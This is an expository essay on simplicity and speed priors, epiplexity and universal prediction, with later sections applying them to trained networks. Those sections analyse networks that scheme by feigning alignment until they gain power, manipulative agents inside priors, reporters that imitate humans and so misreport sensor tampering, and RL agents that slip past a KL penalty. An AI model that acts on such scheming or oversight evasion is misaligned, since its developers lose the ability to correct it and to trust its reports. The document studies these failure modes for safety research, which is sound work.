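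Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop this view in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. No learner can do better than chance on every possible problem, so each needs an initial bias, which can't come from experience because learning from experience already requires one. They propose a bias towards methods that are accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning methods that have short programs given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can outperform universal induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. Being fast doesn't give a predictor such information. They regard universal induction as optimal given unlimited computing, and practical systems as at best approximations of it.

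On this view, a penalty for running time is like a weather forecaster's grid. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks several kilometres wide because smaller ones would take too long to compute, not because they think air comes in blocks. A reasoner can likewise leave out a slow hypothesis because it wouldn't produce a prediction in time, without thinking it any less likely to be true.

One participant in the online discussion *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* asked whether the speed prior's less accurate predictions already show that it isn't the "true prior". Another questioned whether a prior can be true at all, since probability is in the mind. But if someone penalizes long running times because of a belief about how the world works, that belief should have consequences we can test.

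### The quantum-computing test

Physics offers a test because ordinary computers are slow at simulating quantum ones. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, consists of 2^n numbers, called amplitudes. A brute-force simulation updates all of them at each operation, so every extra qubit doubles the work and adds one bit to the charge for running time.

Schmidhuber concluded in 2003 that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well" because it would need too many resources. He also predicted that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, come from a fast pseudorandom generator. In the lecture, he says that machines that simulate quantum systems may work nicely, but a universal quantum computer able to break cryptographic codes will not.

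The best machines of 2026 show no sign of such a barrier. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on an IBM processor that used 64 qubits for the computation and 12 to detect errors. They started with a type of circuit whose accuracy they could measure directly, then added 314 T gates, operations that make the circuit hard to simulate. They discarded all but about one run in 2,600 because of errors, and still collected 1,389 samples in under 15 minutes. The fidelity, which measures how close the machine came to the intended state (1 is perfect), was at least 0.349. A brute-force simulation would take about 2^75 steps and around 300 million terabytes of memory, and they found the other leading classical methods impractical too.

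Such claims don't always last. Martiel and colleagues mention that an earlier version of their circuit, with a simpler layout, was simulated classically in about 159 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. In December 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) still described a 70-qubit run, probably the earlier version, as beyond classical computers. Martiel and colleagues also say that discarding faulty runs can't work indefinitely, because larger circuits leave too few good ones.

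Error correction avoids that problem and is also improving. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman 2026) describes a computation on Helios that uses a universal set of operations and corrects errors as it runs. According to Rojas, the physicist Robin Blume-Kohout thinks a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson is confident of the theory but says he doesn't know how many years the engineering will take.

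These results count against a loose reading of Schmidhuber's prediction, but they hardly test the speed prior. If computing our universe takes 2^817 steps, another 2^75 make no noticeable difference. A brute-force simulation of a quantum computer would add noticeably to the total only at around 800 error-free qubits, after which each further qubit would halve the probability that the machine works. At 1,000 qubits, the odds against it working would be at least 2^183 to 1.

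Even breaking a code with a quantum computer might not settle the matter, because the prior's penalty depends on the fastest way to compute what we observe. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number takes roughly 2^112 steps by the best-known classical methods. A program could simulate our world, detect when someone was using a quantum computer to factor a number, and compute the factors classically. This would require extra code but hardly any extra time. A clearer test would use about a thousand error-free qubits on a problem with no classical shortcut, but nobody has built such a machine.

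A deeper problem with the figure of 2^817 is that it assumes a classical program can update the universe cell by cell. If quantum mechanics holds for all matter, the number of amplitudes grows exponentially with the number of particles. With about 10^80 particles, the penalty for running time would be at least on the order of 10^80 bits, and a thousand-qubit computer would again make no difference. The prediction therefore depends on the universe already being computed with classical shortcuts wherever nobody can detect them. Schmidhuber accepts something like this, since he assumes that a deterministic classical machine computes the universe.

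The effect of charging for running time also depends on the choice of machine. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, discuss the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with access to random bits can efficiently simulate any realistic computer. Working quantum computers would probably make the thesis false. If we measure running time on a quantum machine, a circuit of a few thousand operations takes a few thousand steps, which adds only about 12 bits, and the speed prior no longer predicts any difficulty. The comparison of A and B could also change. If A spends its 2^400 steps searching an unstructured list, Grover's quantum algorithm needs only about 2^200, so A would score 500 and lead B by 190 bits. Anyone who treats the time charge as a belief about the world therefore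 also needs a view about what kind of computer the world runs on.

### Does the charge stop manipulation?

A time charge penalises a program that evolves a civilisation, lets it study other worlds and then reads what it writes, but it also penalises the intended hypothesis, which computes a universe too. In one example in the last section, the agents' program was 2,208 bits shorter. If the intended hypothesis takes 2^817 steps, the agents' program keeps its lead under S_Kt unless it takes more than 2^3025 steps. Simulating our world inside theirs might slow it down by a factor of a billion, but that would add only 30 bits to its charge. A logarithmic charge is therefore too weak to offset such a large difference in length.

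A much steeper penalty on running time, or a hard limit, would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, but it would also exclude the intended hypothesis and leave only fast approximations. Cohen and Christiano, who disagreed about whether agents could control the universal prior, also debated online whether agents could win the competition among these approximations.

Christiano argued that agents can trade program length against speed better than the prior can. Suppose our physics takes n bits to describe, while a fast and accurate approximation takes many more, N bits, because it contains many special tricks. The prior penalizes a program that states the approximation directly for all N bits. Agents can start from the n-bit laws and work out the tricks by reasoning, so their program is much shorter, and the reasoning adds only running time.

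For example, suppose a program that computes the approximation directly is 2,000 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, while a program that contains agents is 300 bits long and takes 2^200 steps to find and run the same approximation. Under Kt, the direct program scores 2,040 and the program with agents scores 500, so the prior favors the agents. It favors the direct program only if each doubling of time adds more than about 10.6 bits to the score. If the agents need only 2^100 steps, that rate has to be above about 28. This illustrates Christiano's point that no single rate is safe. He expects that the more computation the underlying physics requires, the steeper the charge must be.

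Cohen replied that everybody has to trade length against speed. Anyone choosing from an infinite list of hypotheses must favour some over others, and the agents' better ranking is what a prior becomes after updating on evidence. Christiano disagreed, arguing that scientists who know the laws can judge an approximation by working out how closely it follows them, before they test it on any data. The speed prior gains this ability only from its programs that reason, which are also the ones that might contain agents with their own goals.

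Cohen then looked for a program that would find the approximation without agents. It could try every possible approximation and keep the best one that was fast enough. Its description would be short, but searching every 2,000-bit program takes about 2^2000 steps, so the penalty for running time would cancel the saving in length. Christiano pointed out that such a program would have practically no weight. A cleverer search would avoid this penalty, and Christiano asked for one that no program containing agents could match in both length and speed. Cohen had no complete example, but he observed that the most useful algorithms people have discovered tend to be short, and he expected a good search method to be short too. He also maintained that a program that does science must be shorter than one that does science and then betrays its users. Christiano later added that he had misunderstood a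 detail of Cohen's version of the speed prior, and that part of the discussion had depended on it.

The post *exorcizing the speed prior* argues that manipulative optimisers can't get much weight in a speed prior. A commenter objects that this would work only if no short program could search much better than brute force. Solving a system of linear equations is a counterexample. Trying every possible solution takes exponential time, but Gaussian elimination has a short description and takes polynomial time. The assumption is more plausible for harder problems, but if it held for intelligence in general, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, which the commenter thinks unlikely.

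Christiano saw more hope in penalties that depend almost entirely on speed. One such penalty could measure a hypothesis by the size of the circuit that computes its answer, counting only the work that depends on the particular input. Any reasoning that is the same for every input could then be done in advance and its results built into the circuit without a penalty for their length. Agents who had to think before answering would be slower than a circuit that already contained their conclusions. But *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a theoretical discussion of how to get an AI system to report what it knows, concludes that a speed penalty also needs a substantial preference for simplicity. Christiano also considers it an open question whether the circuit measure would exclude every manipulative hypothesis.

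## What can a learner with limited time recover from a short but slow program?

A speed prior gives slow programs less weight, but a learner with a fixed amount of time can't finish running them. Suppose a 500-bit program takes 2^60 steps to produce a million bits that look patternless. At a billion steps a second, that is more than 36 years. A learner with 2^40 steps, or 18 minutes, has to predict each bit from the earlier ones without the program's output. If it finds no shortcut, it can only give each bit even odds, so it loses a million bits in total, while the universal predictor would lose about 500.

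A learner can also fail to recover a short program because it is hard to find, as with a cipher's output when the learner doesn't have the 128-bit key. Whether the program is too slow to run or too hard to find, the learner has to treat its output as noise, even though that output has a short description.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited time can extract from data. The measure is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

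### Dividing a description into model and noise

A two-part code describes data by giving a model, then the details that the model leaves open. For example, a string of a million bits, each of which is 0 with a probability of 99 per cent, takes a million bits to write out directly. A program of perhaps 100 bits can specify the odds, and an efficient code based on those odds needs about 81,000 more bits for a typical string. The full description of a string x with model P has length(P) + log2 1/P(x) bits, and the minimum description length principle selects the model with the smallest total. Extra detail in the model shortens the total only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

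Finzi and colleagues restrict this code to models that run within a time limit T. Let X be a source of n-bit strings. A model qualifies if, within T(n) steps, it can calculate the probability of any n-bit string and can also generate samples. Let P* be the qualifying model that minimises length(P) + E[log2 1/P(X)], where E is the average over the strings that the source produces. Then

S_T(X) = length(P*) is the epiplexity, and

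H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy.

A sequence of n coin flips has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because "every string is equally likely" is a very short model. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has almost none of either. A source has high epiplexity only if it has many regularities that save more bits in encoding the data than they take to describe.

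A longer time limit can only reduce the total, but can raise or lower epiplexity. In an invented example, a 500-bit program computes how a system develops, and the learner has to predict a million bits of later states from the starting states.

| Steps allowed | Best model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | Even odds for every bit | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| 2^40 | A catalogue of recurring patterns | 5,000 | 300,000 | 305,000 |
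| 2^60 | The original program | 500 | 0 | 500 |

At the middle time limit, the learner's model is ten times as long as the program that generated the data. It lists which patterns recur, how they move and what happens when they collide, because the learner doesn't have time to compute every step.

Pseudorandom data have no such catalogue. Finzi and colleagues prove that under any polynomial time limit, the n-bit output of a secure generator has entropy greater than n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best fast test at telling the output from coin flips. Without a time limit, the entropy is only the length of the seed. The proof turns any better model into a test. If a fast model gave the generator's outputs much more probability than 2^−n, the test could accept exactly the strings that the model rates as highly probable. Few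 coin-flip strings would pass, since the probabilities add up to 1, but the generator's outputs would pass often.

The average over strings is essential here because a model for one fixed string could contain the seed, and the total would then be little more than 128 bits. A fresh seed for each string prevents this. But if the source uses the same key every time, the definition allows a model that contains the key, even if no learner could work it out from the data. Finzi and colleagues count training time towards the limit when they measure epiplexity in practice, but a program that starts with the key needs no training. Formally, then, epiplexity is the length of the best fast program, whether or not a learner could find it.

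An older measure called sophistication divides a description in a similar way but without a time limit. No fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular string has more than a certain amount of sophistication, often only a few thousand bits. Simply adding a time limit makes the measure useless, because an interpreter with a built-in timeout then serves as a short model for every string, and everything else counts as data.

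### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three results of information theory that seem to conflict with experience. To test their explanations, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and estimated how many bits of structure each one had absorbed. The simpler of their two methods adds up, over training, how far the network's loss exceeds its final value. The estimate is low for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls at once, but high when the loss declines slowly over a long time. In the more rigorous method, a trained network generates examples for a second network, and the estimate is the number of bits needed to specify those examples to it. This method is two to ten times slower and usually gives estimates several times smaller.

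One of the paradoxes is that deterministic computations can barely increase K, yet people seem to learn a great deal from them. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. The rules take a few hundred bytes and the training method has a short description, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by examining every line of play.

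The experiment used rows of 64 cells, in which each cell changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so the generating programs differ only in an 8-bit number. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row, with 100 million symbols of data for each rule. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the networks soon predicted perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. On rule 30 the networks made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, and on this rule the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

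Another paradox is that language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, even though describing x and then y takes almost exactly as many bits as describing y and then x if running time doesn't matter. Finzi and colleagues prove that order matters for a one-way permutation, which rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Predicting the output and then the input has a higher time-bounded entropy than the opposite order, because a model that gave the correct input a reasonable probability could reverse the function by generating samples. The proof guarantees a gap that grows faster than any multiple of log n, though that may still be tiny compared with n.

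They also trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on five billion characters of online chess games. Some records gave the moves and then the final position, while others gave the position first, so the network had to infer a game that could have led to it. With enough compute, the position-first order had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two kinds of network did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

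The remaining paradox is that a model seems able to learn things that the process behind its data doesn't contain, even though a model that fits the data perfectly only matches that process. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to solve the case.

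In the experimental version, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h hidden cells, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value. The training needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as if the network were trying all 2^h possibilities. Epiplexity also rose with h.

A similar effect appeared with random sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol sets the odds for the next. The network received a table of these odds with some entries missing. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the network then had to learn both to use the given odds and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, although the program that produced the sequences does no estimating.

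### Does computation create information?

These results don't contradict the theorem that K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, because K allows programs that the learner has no time to run or no way to find. A similar theorem holds with a time limit if a short, fast program can turn f(x) back into x. Applying f then adds at most about the length of that program to the learner's total. A computation can therefore create information for a learner with limited time only if it is hard to undo.

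The learner's prior knowledge matters too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a deterministic simulator of market crises. Its output can teach a risk model a lot, but if the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given the code can fall sharply. This assumes that the learner has time to run the code. AlphaZero's trained network is valuable even to someone who has the rules of chess and the training method, because it saves thousands of hours of computing. Bennett made the same point about tables of the moon's positions. Much of what such a computation produces could be called "stored work", a less surprising name than "new information".

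Random-looking information can provably increase if one-way functions exist, because a generator can raise the time-bounded entropy from the length of its seed to nearly the length of its output. The case for new structure is much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have an epiplexity of at least a constant times log n, which for a billion-bit string is only about 30 bits times the constant. The source in the proof also contains a secret key longer than this bound, so it doesn't show a learner's model outgrowing the program that made the data. They think such growth probably has no fixed limit, but they haven't proved it.

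The experiments with cellular automata don't prove it either. Evolving 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 updates, and the 100 million symbols of test data take about 4.8 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A program of a few hundred bits could predict every row perfectly within the time limit, so both epiplexity and entropy, as formally defined, are close to zero for all three rules. The measured values describe a transformer that must produce the final row without writing down the rows in between. Considering only this kind of network accounts for nearly the whole result here. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but expect it to make little difference in most cases.

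In another of their experiments, they ran rule 54 for 64 steps and trained some networks to predict the last row directly and others to write out every fourth row on the way. With little computing, the direct method gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the networks grew and trained for longer. Beyond a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself. This is the same rise and fall as in the invented example above.

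For text and photographs, nobody has a short program that runs in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues compared five billion symbols each of web text, chess games and small images, and found the most epiplexity in text and the least in images, where over 99 per cent of the information was noise. They also derive a formula for ever larger networks from published measurements of how loss falls with size and data. For text, it gives about 90 billion bits of structure in a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 3 per cent of the total description. Hutter roughly estimated that the laws of physics take 16,000 bits to describe. Finzi and colleagues accept that a program simulating physics might model such data with far fewer bits of structure, but no physical computer could run it.

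### Can a fast learner predict everything that fast programs produce?

Solomonoff suggested making his predictor computable by replacing K with K^t. His guarantee still holds for sequences that fast programs generate, but it remained unclear whether anyone could do the calculation quickly. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove that a fast universal predictor exists if time-bounded complexity is easy to estimate.

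In their setting, an unknown program of s bits, which may make random choices, produces a series of n-bit symbols within t steps. The predictor receives s, t and the symbols so far, and guesses the next one. At all but a fraction δ of positions, the probability that its guess falls in any given set of symbols must be within ε of the true probability that the next symbol does. The proof assumes a fast randomised method that takes a string x and a time limit t and returns a number between K(x) and K^t(x), give or take a constant multiple of the logarithm of x's length. The number can fall anywhere in that range, even when K(x) and K^t(x) are far apart.

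Given such a method, the predictor runs in time polynomial in t. The number of symbols it needs is proportional to s, but the other factors are large. If s is 1,000, each symbol is one bit, and ε and δ are both 10 per cent, the formula gives about 10^14 symbols, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second version, which requires the length of the series in advance, needs only about a million symbols, but its running time can grow as t to a power proportional to 1/δ. Even with unlimited time, any predictor needs at least about 110,000 symbols, again ignoring constants.

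This guarantee is consistent with the last section's argument that no fast predictor can succeed on every sequence that fast programs produce, because the predictor here is allowed more time than the program it predicts. A program that computed the predictor's forecasts in order to contradict them would need more than t steps, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

The assumption is strong, because the estimator would break every pseudorandom generator. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, the output has a K^t of little more than 128, so the estimate would be low. For a million coin flips, K is almost always close to a million, so the estimate would be high. The estimates would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits. Finzi and colleagues assume that secure generators exist, so their theorems and the fast universal predictor rest on incompatible assumptions,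 both of which may be false.

Estimating the length of the shortest program is also easier than finding the program. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Search-to-Decision Reductions for Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how to use such estimates to find the program. Suppose we can tell whether a string has a fast program of about s bits. To find such a program for a string x, we append a guess at the program's first bit to x, check whether the longer string still has a fast program of about s bits, and continue bit by bit. Correct guesses add almost nothing to the program's length, because a program that prints x can easily print part of itself as well.

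Some wrong guesses also pass the check. There are at most 2^d of them, up to a polynomial factor, where d = K^t(x) − K(x) is the number of bits that a slower program would save. For most strings d is small and the search is quick. If x has a much shorter but slower program, many more wrong guesses can pass, which makes the best fast program harder to find even though the learner can't run the slower one. Mazor and Pass can limit the extra time to 2^(cs) for any fixed c above zero, but that is still exponential.

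In one theorem that needs no unproved assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a family of polynomial-time methods that can predict the next bit of any sequence, to a chosen accuracy, if some other efficient method can. They also show that an efficient method that predicts this well exists exactly when a fast code can describe each block, given the earlier blocks, in close to the fewest possible bits on average. The theorem doesn't determine which real sources meet this condition, and they concede that their method may be too slow in practice.

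### Neth's dilemma

A fast predictor would also face the dilemma that Neth raised for computable approximations to the universal prior. The uncomputable priors of two different machines each give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. By a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics, the largest difference between their predictions then almost surely shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

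Predictors that use computable approximations on different machines may not converge. Suppose two predictors, each on its own machine, consider only programs that take at most n^2 steps to print n bits. If one machine has a fast built-in routine for a sequence that takes n^3 steps on the other, the first predictor soon learns to predict the sequence, while the second may give even odds on each bit forever. Relying on convergence therefore requires a prior that nobody can compute, so anyone who wants a usable predictor needs another reason to prefer one machine.

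If time-bounded complexity is easy to estimate, the predictor of Hirahara and Nanashima offers a partial solution. If s and t are large enough, two versions on different machines would both come within ε of any source within those limits at most positions, and therefore within 2ε of each other. That may be enough for science, but supporters of the prior promised universal convergence. Neither version has any guarantee for a source that is too slow.

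### Where the hardness assumptions stand

| Assumption | Results that use it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | The theorems of Finzi and colleagues on pseudorandom data, order and growing epiplexity | Unproved; would imply P ≠ NP |
| Time-bounded complexity is easy to estimate | The fast universal predictor of Hirahara and Nanashima | Unproved; would follow from P = NP |
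| Exponential Time Hypothesis | None of these | Refuted in October 2026 |

All these theorems still hold despite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A one-way function only has to be hard to invert in polynomial time, and the new algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, though faster than exponential, aren't known to run in polynomial time.

P versus NP matters more, but only P = NP would settle the question, by making fast universal prediction possible and ruling out one-way functions. If P ≠ NP, the hard cases might still be so rare that a fast method could estimate complexity for nearly every string, which would also rule out one-way functions. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow describes the problem as open, believes that P ≠ NP, and doesn't expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine. A commenter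 replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people might once have thought the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres equally hopeless. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, late November 2026) reports talk of unpublished results, which can't be checked until a proof is published.

Some candidates for one-way functions look less safe than they did. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) infers from hints and second-hand reports that P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard, probably offers much less than its intended 128 bits of security, but notes that no public paper explains why. Recht's *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (2026) dismisses similar rumours about RSA and points out that the security of public-key encryption depends on a different question from P versus NP. Even if both P-256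 and RSA were broken, one-way functions could still exist. The random-number generator in JAX, a software library for machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher that relies on neither factoring nor elliptic curves.

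## Do these arguments carry over to trained neural networks?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training starts with random parameters, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score well. We can think of the finished parameters as a program that SGD found. If SGD tends to find short programs among those that score well, we might be able to use arguments about simplicity priors to predict what kind of network training produces.

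A trained network's algorithm could be "short" in two senses. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines rewriting the algorithm in a language such as Python and measuring the length of the code. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of language. He often counts the parameters the network uses for the algorithm instead, because this avoids an arbitrary choice of language and measures a resource that SGD has to work with. He thinks SGD plausibly favours algorithms that need fewer parameters, because they leave more parameters for other work, which should raise the score. He also mentions evidence that random parameters produce simple functions more often than complicated ones, so SGD may be biased towards simplicity from the start, but he hasn't examined this evidence in depth. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* thinks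 that priors over programs, whether they favour short or fast ones, are a poor guide to large networks, and that the most important factor is how likely the random starting parameters are to produce a given function.

### A fixed number of steps

Unlike a program under the universal prior, a network has a fixed number of steps for each output. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer does a limited amount of work. In one of his estimates, Carlsmith assumes 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps. If a computation needs more sequential steps than the network has, and there is no shortcut, the network can't do it in one pass, however short the program is. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point out that a transformer of fixed size is therefore not a universal machine. They prove that transformers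 can imitate any program within a given time limit, but the number of layers in their construction grows in proportion to that limit.

Generating text relaxes this restriction. A chatbot writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written, so each token gives it another pass through the layers. At 10,000 steps per pass, 100,000 tokens of written reasoning allow a billion steps in sequence. That is 100,000 times the limit for a single pass, but only about 17 doublings. The 500-bit program in the last section, which runs for 2^60 steps, would still take more than 100 trillion tokens. The text is also a bottleneck, because results from the last layers can get back to the first layers only as written tokens.

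Extra layers usually make the network's description longer too, since each layer has its own parameters. Levin complexity adds one bit when the running time doubles, whereas doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of parameters. Shaw and colleagues calculate how many bits they need to describe a transformer that imitates a program of a given length. If all the layers share one set of parameters and the description is shortened in a few other ways, the total is close to the length of the program plus the logarithm of the memory limit. Without these reductions, their bound grows in proportion to both the memory and the time limit. A network that generates text reuses the same parameters for every token, so it can run for longer without a longer description.

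### One goal or many habits

A network that has to behave well in 10,000 kinds of situation would need ten million bits to store a separate 1,000-bit rule for each. It could save space by storing a single goal and working out what to do in each situation. Christiano's agents saved space in a similar way by starting from short laws and working out a fast approximation by reasoning.

The stored goal might not be the one the trainers wanted. A network with some other long-term goal could reason that SGD will change it if it scores badly, so it should behave well until it has more power. Carlsmith calls such a network a schemer. Many different goals could motivate this behaviour, so training could settle on the simplest of them, whereas a network that has the goal its trainers intended must have that particular one.

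Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts like honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up, on average, at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. A schemer can't save even that much, because it has to represent what its trainers want in order to pretend. It saves only on the pointer to the concept that serves as its goal. If the network has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs about 50 bits to point to a typical one. At one parameter per bit, this is a twenty-billionth of the network. The ten million bits of rules are therefore the wrong comparison, because a network that already represents what its trainers want also needs only a pointer to make that its goal.

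The argument also has an odd consequence. If SGD were strongly biased towards the simplest long-term goal, a network that learned to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen, partly because he expects the path SGD takes to matter.

Scheming also takes time on every input. The network has to conclude that scoring well serves its goal and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. Carlsmith supposes that the first takes at least ten of the 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per cent of the computation, compared with a saving of at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He guesses that the extra time matters more than the saved parameters. But the two percentages measure different resources, and nobody has established that losing 0.1 per cent of the steps hurts a network more than losing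 0.0001 per cent of the parameters.

A network might also do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or do it once and store the conclusion. A stored conclusion takes up parameters instead of time, and SGD could then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and thinks differences this small could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as when training stops. All these figures come from assumptions rather than measurements of a network.

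### Lookup tables

If schemers have to think longer, a penalty on running time might prevent scheming. Hubinger objects in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty produces a lookup table of the training data. For example, a table of all products of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. A program can find any entry with about 20 yes-or-no choices, but the table contains no answer for 1,000 times 1,000.

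Whether these arguments carry over depends on how one measures time. A commenter notes that if time is measured by circuit depth, looking up an entry in a table of n entries takes about log n steps. Checking whether a number is odd takes the same short time for numbers of any size, so for that task the rule is faster than the table. The reply is that realistic tasks are rarely so easy.

Milder penalties can also make a network fail on new data. Hubinger imagines a program that predicts how spheres bounce in a box. The simplest method checks every pair for a collision, which for 1,000 spheres means 499,500 checks at each moment. If nearly all the collisions in training are between neighbours, checking only neighbouring pairs is faster, but this method fails once the spheres mix. Hubinger accepts that varied training data with plenty of mixing would solve the problem.

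A fast network might also run its own search for a way to do its task. The quickest search tends to find methods that are easy to find, which Hubinger expects to be short. So even if training penalises running time, the network could end up using a method that a simplicity prior would favour. A simplicity prior has a similar problem, since the simplest search may use a different measure of simplicity from the prior's.

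These are thought experiments, but Hubinger also cites measurements. Networks just large enough to fit their training data often do worse on new data than larger ones, an effect known as double descent. Since larger networks need more computation, this seems to count against choosing the fastest network that fits. But networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth alone might not hurt performance much.

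### Reading facts out of a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about a network that predicts what sensors will show. If someone tampers with the sensors, the predictor's internal state may represent what happened even though the images it predicts look normal. ARC wants to train a second network, the reporter, to use that internal state to answer questions about what is really going on.

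Two kinds of reporter would fit training data labeled by people. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and reports them. A human imitator works out what a person looking at the sensor readings would say. They give different answers only when the person would be wrong, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases.

A simplicity prior might favour the imitator, because a short predictor doesn't guarantee a short translator. Suppose the world is a huge Game of Life and the predictor simulates it cell by cell. The rule fits in one sentence: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Gliders don't appear in the rule, and nothing in the predictor's state is labelled as one. To report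 whether a machine built out of gliders has broken down, the translator has to find the gliders among billions of cells and then recognise the machines they form. The cells determine the answer, but extracting it may take a long program or a long search.

ARC hoped that a penalty on computation would favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, over the imitator, which has to reproduce a person's reasoning for every question. Hubinger is more sceptical because the penalty must also favour simplicity to avoid producing a lookup table, and the translator could be so much longer than the imitator that the penalty would still favour the imitator.

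ARC also proposed penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, because an imitator works with almost any predictor while a translator fits only one. But an imitator could avoid this penalty by storing a copy of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is paired with a different one. Storing the copy takes far too many bits if the predictor is a patternless list of a trillion numbers, but it adds almost nothing to the reporter's length if the predictor is the Game of Life, however many cells the predictor simulates.

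ARC looks for any conceivable case in which a proposal would fail, so the example doesn't show that real networks contain such predictors. More recently, ARC has tried to locate facts inside a model by searching for the reasons behind correlations in its output. It has worked through this method on a simple example with gliders.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a chatbot to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to earn a reward. Since the reward never captures exactly what they want, they also penalise the chatbot for behaving too differently from the original imitation model. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty restrains the chatbot less than it seems to.

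The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a thousand and the agent always takes it, the divergence is about 10 bits. If a human would never take that action, the agent's divergence from the human is infinite. So an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator can be a good model of people, while the agent does something that no person would do.

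Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that predicts human actions with the universal prior. Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the agent's reward function and ξ the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far. Choose any target v below the best expected reward. Some policy then beats the target once E happens, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most about

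K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where d is a small constant. The third term is there because the policy's program needs the number vξ to carry out its search.

The proof takes any hypothesis about how people behave and changes it so that it makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts the actions of a policy that beats the target. The extra instructions take only as many bits as the formula allows. E has never happened, so no data can distinguish the two hypotheses, and the changed one keeps its share of the weight. Agents in the malign prior argument used a similar switch, but here the reinforcement learner only has to exploit a possibility the imitator couldn't rule out.

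If the formula gives 200 bits, that is the total for the rest of the agent's life. An allowance of 0.01 bits per token would reach that total in 20,000 tokens. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

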